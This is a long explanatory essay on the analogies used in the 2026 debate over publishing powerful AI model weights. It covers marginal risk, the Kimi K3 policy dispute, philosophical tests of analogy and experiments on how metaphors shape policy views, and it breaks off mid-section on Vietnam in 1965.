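# Analogies in the debate over releasing powerful AI models: nuclear weapons, pathogens, firearms, encryption and open-source software

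## What does releasing a model mean, and which comparisons shape the debate?

The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can keep it on its own computers and sell access to it, or publish it as files that anyone may download. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing the most powerful models is safe, and much of their argument relies on analogies. People compare the files to nuclear material, a pathogen, a gun, encryption or open-source software, and draw different conclusions from each comparison about what the law should allow.

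### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them on a vast amount of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Further training then shapes how it answers. The finished weights and the model's code are enough to run it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model takes far more powerful machines than most people own.

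Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A model can be both open-weight and hosted. When Kimi K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it through one online marketplace, most of them at the price its developer charged. Those companies can refuse customers or filter requests, but they have no control over someone who runs a private copy.

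Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, trains its models to refuse some requests. It also uses automated systems to screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down accounts, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. The screening and account controls are part of the hosted service, so a downloaded model comes only with the safeguards built in through training.

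Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves. It is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write summaries in its own format, and someone else can use the same technique to teach a model to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

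After publishing a model, the developer keeps some powers. It can release a corrected version, though nobody has to switch to it. It can take down its own download page, but existing copies will still work. It can also set licence terms and pursue businesses that break them. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with the developer once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Such terms work against businesses that can be identified and located. But the developer can no longer see how people use the copies, block a request, cut off a user or recall the files.

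### Marginal risk

Loss of control does not by itself show that a release does harm. A criminal who wants a convincing phishing email can already turn to other models, a search engine or a competent accomplice. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed that people judge open models by their marginal risk: the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. As a formula:

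marginal risk = E[harm with the release] − E[harm without the release]

Here E stands for expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals using the tools they already have will cause $500 million of damage next year, and that releasing one more open-weight model would raise this to $520 million. The marginal risk of that model is $20 million. If defenders could also use it to prevent $50 million of the damage, the total would fall to $470 million and the marginal risk would be minus $30 million.

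Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names a specific threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Using these steps, they found that the research available at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk in most of the areas they examined.

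The formula leaves much open to argument, including what "without the release" means. A developer that does not publish its weights may still offer the model as a hosted service, so the proper comparison is often between published weights and hosted access, rather than between release and no access at all. Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next one. If five models each add $20 million of expected harm, a reviewer who takes them one at a time sees a small increase each time, while the total rises by $100 million. Marginal risk also covers only harm, so a decision about release has to count the model's benefits as well.

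### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that the model beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of one kind of programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed the strongest proprietary models, as Uren (2026) noted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

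Reports of a possible ban appeared on 20 July. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had tried in 2025 to keep American companies away from Chinese open models, and Kimi K3 was reviving the effort. The Commerce Department had considered placing several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House had considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation had stopped these plans. "Ban" was a loose word for what officials had in mind, since one source expected slower pressure through purchasing rules and warnings to companies rather than an outright prohibition.

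David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Another unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, such laboratories "or their allies" brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. This claim is second-hand and names no company. There is better evidence for the milder charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which Axios reported on 22 July in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

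Later that week senior officials accused Moonshot of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation. The same officials were careful to praise open models in general. Axios, in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), read this distinction as possible groundwork for acting against Chinese companies without broadly limiting open weights.

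The industry answered on Friday 24 July, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories opened with the example of the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet, and argued that the United States faced a similar choice with AI. They wrote that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They granted that the risks are "real and distinct", because a developer loses control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws that a closed company might miss. They asked the government to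 avoid "premature restrictions" and did not mention China or Moonshot.

Accounts of who signed differ because the list grew. The first version had 25 names and did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reported that afternoon in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI then signed while Google was still missing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). Google had signed by Monday. PPC Land (2026) reported that the letter had 77 signatories on 24 July, including OpenAI and Google, but that must describe a later list. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, still without Anthropic's.

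Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would miss the people he worried about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

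Amodei agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. In the formula above, the signatories expect defenders' gains to hold down the marginal risk, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely in some fields. He wanted tests before release to determine which is true.

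Amodei's denial is narrower than it may sound. Mandatory tests are useful only if a model can fail them, so his policy could keep particular open models off the market without banning open models as a category. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* called his statement ambiguous because he praises only open models without dangerous hacking abilities, and the industry expects open models to have those abilities within a year.

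No general ban followed. The tests the White House outlined to companies on 4 August were voluntary and left out American open-weight models, Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media. An order from late July barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal agencies, but the order became public only in October, TechSpot reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. In November the two House committees added a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese firm whose cheap telecoms equipment American carriers bought for years before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. This comparison concerns dependence on a foreign supplier more than publication.

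### Who stands to gain

Both sides of this dispute have a financial stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheap open models could reduce their profit margins, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips on which models run, so it gains customers when more organisations have models to run. It also has a defensive interest. Artzi (2026) observed in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if many organisations train and run models, fewer of them will be strong enough to design their own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who disclosed that he also works for Google DeepMind, included academics like himself among the interested parties because their research depends on open models.

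Other signatories buy models instead of making them. An executive at Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese competition would put welcome pressure on prices. Forlini suspected that OpenAI had a different motive and feared a government that decides which models a company may offer. Weeks earlier, a June order had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. Moonshot also has an interest, because its licence gives it a claim on any large company that sells access to Kimi K3.

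These interests only roughly predict which side each party takes. OpenAI signed a letter defending its cheaper rivals, and Amodei opposed a ban that he said would have protected American AI companies from competition. A motive is a reason to check a claim about security, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

### Five comparisons

The argument in the July letter depends on comparing model weights to open-source software. Programmers publish code so that others can use it and find and fix its flaws. People who see weights the same way want governments to allow unrestricted publication and to support it with computing power and shared tools.

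People who compare model weights with encryption cite the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software and then lifted most of the restrictions. They conclude that controls on information that people can copy will fail abroad and do damage at home.

Both sides of the debate compare AI models to firearms. Astral Codex Ten reported that some supporters of open models adapt an old slogan about guns, saying "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Artzi likened the safeguards on closed models to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table, a comparison that fits rules on storage, licences and checks on buyers.

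Comparing the release of a model to the release of a pathogen emphasizes that the model spreads and that nobody can recall it. This comparison suggests a policy of containment, with secure facilities, vetted staff, and a review before anything leaves the facility.

People who compare powerful AI models to nuclear weapons have in mind a catastrophe that a small number of actors could cause. They favour the strictest regime of the five analogies, in which a few licensed holders guard the dangerous material, inspectors check on them, and states agree by treaty to stop its spread.

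## How can an analogy support a conclusion?

Each of these comparisons starts from a case in which people already know how some policy turned out, and moves to a case in which they don't. Writers on analogy call the familiar case the source and the new one the target. The simplest form of the argument is this:

1. The source case has features F and outcome Q.
2. The target case also has features F.
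3. So the target case will probably have outcome Q.

Both premises of an argument by analogy can be true and its conclusion false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for separating good arguments by analogy from bad ones, though there are useful tests. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, a book on the subject, Easwaran wrote that these arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well. The release of powerful AI models is also not yet well understood.

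### A drug tested on rats

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also dull pain, as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did.

The step from rats to people is an argument by analogy. Rats are the source case, people are the target case, and the outcome Q is that the drug dulls pain. The features F are whatever in a rat's body makes the drug work. Pharmacologists now know that morphine-like drugs bind to particular receptors on nerve cells, and that people have these receptors too. In the 1930s nobody knew this, so researchers had only the general similarity between mammals to go on. That gave them good reason to try the drug cautiously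 on people, but little reason to be sure of the result.

How good an analogy is depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. Morphine-like drugs make many patients vomit, but the same rats would be a bad guide to this side effect because rats cannot vomit.

### Which similarities count?

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard account of how to lay out such a comparison in a 1966 book on models in science. She listed the features of the two cases side by side and sorted them into three groups, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that may or may not hold in the target. The disputed outcome always starts in the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer.

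| Feature | Rats | People | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors for morphine-like drugs | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Ability to vomit | No | Yes | Negative |
| The new drug dulls pain | Yes | Not yet known | Neutral |

Counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge an analogy, because there is no natural way to count properties. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, reasoned that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they will agree in another. But "is a mammal" could count as one similarity or several hundred. The person making the list also has a case to argue, so an advocate will think of more similarities and a critic of more differences.

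Hesse's simplest example shows why counting similarities and differences fails. As *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) describes it, someone wonders whether there are people on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The similarity and the difference hardly cancel out, because people need air but not a spherical planet.

Hesse therefore required some observable similarity between the two cases and a causal link between the shared features and the outcome. She also rejected any analogy in which the target was known to lack an essential feature of the source. Her critics think these conditions exclude too much. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He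 was right, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to pointed rods. It is also impossible to say which features are essential without knowing what the analogy is for, as in the example of the rats that cannot vomit.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people understand an analogy by carrying over relations between things and leaving behind the things' own traits. Someone who hears that a battery is like a reservoir understands that both store energy and release it to power something else. The analogy doesn't depend on their shapes, which both tend to be cylindrical, or on their sizes, which are very different. People also leave some relations behind. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but ignore that it is hotter. The difference in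 mass belongs to a connected system of facts that explains why planets go round the sun, while the difference in temperature does not. Gentner called this preference for connected relations systematicity.

Anyone with a copy of a song or a model's weights can make another without the publisher's help, so withdrawing the original leaves the copies in use. This is the similarity that matters for a decision about AI, while the fact that both are computer files is a surface trait.

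A well-connected analogy can still mislead. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars, which is freezing, matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so life is more plausible on ancient Mars despite the weaker similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an objection to Gentner's principle as a measure of an analogy's strength. The objection is less damaging to her 1983 theory as psychology, since Gentner treated the plausibility of an inference as separate from how people arrive at it.

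People also tend to recall cases for their surface similarity rather than their structure. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to argue persuasively about a situation with the same underlying structure as a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film in their argument when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when it didn't. In ordinary life, cases that look alike often share a structure too, and experts are better at recalling cases that share only structure. Still, the first comparison that occurs to someone in a debate about AI may not be the most useful one.

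### Bartha's test

The philosopher Paul Bartha holds that an argument by analogy must meet two conditions, which he summarises in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). There must be a clear connection between F and Q in the source case, and no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

Bartha imagines an advocate presenting an analogy to a polite but sceptical critic. The advocate must say exactly which features of the source case were essential to the outcome. Bartha calls these the critical factors. The critic then checks the target for each one. At least one must be known to be present and none may be known to be absent, but it may still be unknown whether the target has the rest.

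Suppose an advocate says that governments should license downloads of model weights in the way that they control strong painkillers. The advocate explains that prescription rules limit misuse because a pharmacist can refuse to hand over any dose, and because the patient uses the dose up. A critic replies that a person who has downloaded a model can give copies to a thousand others without further approval and still have it afterwards. Two critical factors are known to be absent, so the argument for licensing downloads fails. The same comparison still supports controls on access to a hosted model, because every request passes through a provider that can refuse it.

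A failed analogy leaves its conclusion unsupported but does not prove it false. The critic has shown that licences would not work in the way that prescriptions do, but they might still work in some other way.

Even an argument that passes the test establishes only that its conclusion is, in Bartha's terms, a serious possibility worth investigating. That is enough for a scientist choosing which hypothesis to test next, but a government about to restrict a technology, or to allow its irreversible release, needs to find out whether the unknown factors are present.

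John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that a general test can be of much use. He argues that every good analogy rests on some particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and inferred that there were mountains there. He relied on the fact that straight rays of sunlight produce shadows in the same way on the moon as on Earth. Someone who knows that fact has almost no need for the comparison with Earth. Bartha accepts this for Galileo, but replies that people often reason well by analogy before they know the general fact. Bartha also wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, so he is hardly a neutral judge of his rivals. The dispute matters less for policy than it may seem, because both philosophers would have the advocate look for whatever made the source case turn out as it did.

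### Discovery, explanation, policy and persuasion

People can use an analogy to find hypotheses even when the things compared have little in common. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light hydrogen emits. The comparison turned out to be wrong, but it gave them something definite to measure. Similarly, someone who compares AI to nuclear technology may ask what corresponds to uranium, and the question can be useful even if nothing does.

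An analogy used to explain something has to get the relevant relations right, but it can be wrong about everything else. Teachers compare electric current to flowing water because this helps students see how voltage, current and resistance are related. Students know that electricity doesn't leak from a cut wire the way water leaks from a cut pipe, so this difference doesn't mislead them. But they can be misled if they carry over more of the comparison than the teacher intended.

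In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many used the comparison in ways that do not depend on close similarity. Some borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy to describe rivalry between states. Others used failed nuclear policies as warnings, or cited the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments had once taken radical ideas seriously. Hatz therefore concludes that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons often miss the point. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not extend to copying a nuclear policy, which Hatz agrees would require a much closer likeness.

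An analogy can justify a policy only if the two cases share whatever made the policy succeed or fail. Courts have long compared cases in this way. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a ginger beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs had caused a lift to collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane resembles a lift more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the judges based the distinction on whether the injured person had a chance to inspect the product.

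Finding causes is harder in policy history than in a laboratory. A researcher can give a drug to one group of rats and withhold it from another, but no one can rerun the Cold War without arms control. Several works in Hatz's review acknowledge this problem, and one notes that nuclear history is a single case.

To persuade, an analogy needs only a likeness that the audience will accept, and experiments on audiences can test whether it works. An advocate may choose a comparison because it is frightening or reassuring. The same words can serve several purposes at once, so a listener can accept "AI is like nuclear weapons" as a helpful way to think about catastrophe without agreeing to set up a body to inspect AI.

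### Seven features to compare

Seven features are likely to be critical in deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because each affects the harm that a release adds, the benefits it brings or the chance of enforcing a restriction.

| Feature | What to find out about both the source and the target |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo a release, for instance by recalling or destroying what got out? |
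| Cost of copying | How much money, time and skill does another working copy take? |
| Scarce inputs | Does the harm also require something hard to obtain, such as material, skill or computing power? |
| Available substitutes | What else could people use for the same purpose? |
| Offence–defence balance | Does wider access help attackers or defenders more, and how quickly can defenders repair a weakness? |
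| Breadth of legitimate use | How many people have lawful uses for it, and how much do they gain? |
| Visibility | Can outsiders tell who possesses it and what they do with it? |

Counting the matches would repeat Mill's mistake. If a source case resembles model weights in six of these seven respects, but the policy succeeded there because of the seventh, its success doesn't show that the policy would work for model weights.

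Reversibility matters because people decide on a release before they know all its effects. Take an imaginary model whose publication would bring $50 million of benefits a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that it would also cause $1 billion of harm a year, which no one would discover until the end of the first year. If the developer could then withdraw every copy, the expected result would be:

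0.9 × $500 million + 0.1 × ($50 million − $1,000 million) = $355 million

If the copies stayed in use for all ten years, it would be:

0.9 × $500 million + 0.1 × 10 × ($50 million − $1,000 million) = −$500 million

The model and the odds are the same in both cases, but the release is worthwhile only if the developer can reverse it. If it can't, the developer can test the model first. If a year of tests were certain to reveal the danger, the developer could release the model only if it was safe. That would give a 90% chance of nine years of benefits, which is worth $405 million.

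How hard something is to copy determines where a restriction can work. If every copy takes a factory, inspectors can watch the factories. But if a copy takes an hour and a hard disk, a single leak can supply everyone, so the restriction has to work before the first publication. Being easy to copy is different from being irreversible. Nobody can fully undo an oil spill, but the oil doesn't multiply. For AI models, the difficulty of running a copy also matters, because far more people could store Kimi K3 than could run it.

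Scarce inputs can keep a danger small even after a model is public. For example, an attack might require instructions, laboratory skill and a rare material. If a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of getting the instructions, a 10% chance of mastering the skill and a 1% chance of obtaining the material, and these chances are independent, the probability of having all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. A model that supplies perfect instructions raises it to 1 in 1,000. If the model also coaches the attacker well enough to make the chance of mastering the skill 50%, the probability rises to 1 in 200. But if the material were on sale everywhere, the same instructions and coaching would raise it to 1 in 2. A government that guards the material therefore greatly reduces the risk, whether or not the weights are released.

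Some dangerous technologies have no such bottleneck. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". A bottleneck can also limit who can build a technology more than who can use it. Advanced chips are scarce, and several proposals in Hatz's review would control them much as states control the material for nuclear bombs. But a person who downloads a trained model's weights doesn't need the chips that trained it, only enough computing power to run it.

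Marginal risk is measured against the substitutes already available. Substitutes affect benefits too, because customers may move to a foreign supplier. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) raised the question of whether Chinese open models would replace American ones. Access to substitutes can also differ between groups of users. A restriction might delay a small hospital for years but a foreign intelligence service for only a week. An economic model of release, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), takes its title from this problem.

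The offence–defence balance determines whether wide access raises or lowers total harm. Much depends on how quickly people make fixes and install them. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. Attackers could use it on the day of its release. The software's maker might have a fix ready within a week, but a hospital that updates its systems twice a year could remain exposed for months. A developer can shift the balance by giving defenders early access, but not once the weights are public.

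Restricting a technology deprives honest people of more when it has more legitimate uses. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Lawful and harmful uses may also depend on the same ability, so it may be impossible to remove the dangerous part of a model and keep the rest. For example, a programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

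Visibility affects whether anyone can enforce a rule. If officials can't find a banned item, they can't confiscate it, and the ban mainly restrains people who would obey it without enforcement. Possession and use can also differ in how visible they are. The victims of a fraud know that it happened, but they may never learn whether a model wrote the messages, or which one. If both possession and use are hard to see, a government has to act on something it can still see, such as the publication of a model or the large data centres that train new ones.

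## Do analogies change what people and governments decide?

An argument by analogy can persuade an audience even if it fails Bartha's test, or pass the test and change nothing because the people in charge had already decided. Psychologists have tried to measure the effect of analogies by giving different people the same problem and changing only what it reminds them of. Historians can't do that, so they search government records for decisions that are hard to explain unless someone took an analogy seriously.

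### An invented crisis

In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published an experiment on Stanford students taking a course on international conflict. They read about an imaginary crisis in which a large, aggressive state threatened a small democracy that had asked the United States for help. The students recommended a response, from staying out to sending American troops. Everyone got the same military and political facts, and Gilovich varied only incidental details. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, and the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. In the other, they fled in small boats, the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, and the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson. Rusk was Johnson's secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

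The boxcars and Churchill pointed to the Second World War, and so to Munich, where Britain and France agreed in 1938 to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. War followed within a year. People have cited Munich ever since as a reason to confront aggressors early, while they cite Vietnam as a reason to stay out of other countries' wars. Students who read the boxcar version recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the small-boat version. Yet when Gilovich asked how much the crisis resembled each war, the two groups gave much the same answers, so they had apparently not noticed what was influencing them.

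A building's name is no reason to choose a policy, so the experiment is good evidence that surface likenesses can affect advice. It fits Gentner's finding that people recall past cases mainly by their surface similarities. But the participants were students giving advice on paper, with nobody to point out how the case differed from 1938, so the experiment gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a real government.

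### Crime as a beast or a virus

A better-known series of experiments tested metaphors, which leave the comparison unstated. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a literal wild beast or virus. People wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it. They wanted to find the source of the virus, educate residents and stop the spread. The researchers predicted that people would favor similar solutions to crime if a text described crime as a beast or a virus.

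Researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The others proposed social reforms such as better schools. Most students said the statistics had influenced their answer, and only 15 mentioned the metaphor.

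In a further experiment, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" in the opening sentence produced a similar gap, 71% against 54%. The gap disappeared when participants only had to think of a synonym for one of the two words before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group wanted to look further into the police or prisons, but it had no such effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next. Their follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect even in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

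Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these experiments had no neutral version, so a difference in responses to two metaphors doesn't show which one influenced people, or by how much. They added a report that simply called crime "a problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked participants for their preferences before they read anything. After exclusions, the first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans.

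The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 when the report called crime a "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading the report did have a clear effect, whichever word it used. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one.

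Each of the first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance, so they ran the fourth.

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky blamed one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated this option 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform, and combined the relevant part of the fourth experiment with new data of their own. They also ran an experiment that left the option out and asked people to choose between police patrols and better education.

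| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one metaphorical word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014 combined data, neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement | 876 | 54% | 61% |
| The same answers, neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| 2014, patrols or education only | 521 | 61% | 53% |

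The combined data only weakly support the original claim, because one decision about classification reverses the result. That decision has some basis, but the 2011 rating came from only 35 people, and the researchers made the change after the dispute had begun. The experiment with two options is better evidence because it avoids the classification problem. It found a gap of about eight percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. In the same experiment, Republicans chose patrols 22 points more often than Democrats. The 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties, but by 2015 the effect was about a third the size of the party difference.

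A metaphor can probably shift some people's views on releasing AI models a little, but it is unlikely to overcome an opinion they already hold. Participants in these experiments also read only one metaphor and no opposing argument, whereas someone who hears model weights compared to a pathogen in a public debate will soon hear them compared to a library as well.

### Experiments on AI

Few experiments from 2024 to 2026 vary a metaphor for AI and then measure support for a policy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which tested language that describes AI systems as if they were human. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the articles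 described how models "think and make the decisions they do", and another referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

The humanlike wording made little or no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence of no effect.

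A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that its capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Their opinion of AI's effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell (Bayes factor about 37). The articles barely changed whom they held responsible for harm, and the evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive. The nuclear comparison was one of many claims in the articles, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change it caused. The result resembles Steen and colleagues' finding that the subject of a text about crime had more effect than the metaphor in it.

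Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies communication, tested metaphors for biased AI in surveys of 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the effect of a message that described AI results as an echo of society's biases and of the interests of powerful people. People who read it agreed about 6.5% more strongly that biased generative AI causes harm than people who had read nothing. A message with the same metaphor but without the part about power raised agreement by less than 2%. Both messages contained the metaphor, so the difference probably came from their other claims. The surveys also asked about policies such as independent audits, but the reported effects of these metaphors concern people's understanding of bias.

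People also choose metaphors for themselves. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like", and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. These metaphors, together with how warm, competent and humanlike they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. But someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the correlation doesn't show that metaphors change attitudes.

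None of this research tested whether comparing model weights to a gun or to open-source software changes how many people would allow the weights to be published. The closest evidence suggests that a detailed account of a danger can change people's opinions within a single session, but that changing the wording alone has little effect.

### Vietnam in 1965

No experiment reproduces the conditions in which officials decide on a war, with staff, rivals and months to think. In February 1965 President Johnson's administration decided to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and in July it committed the United States to a large ground war in the South. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to examine how they had used three earlier events in making these decisions.

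They saw Munich as a reason not to let communists take South Vietnam. At a White House meeting on 21 July, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared American hesitation to the inaction of the 1930s.

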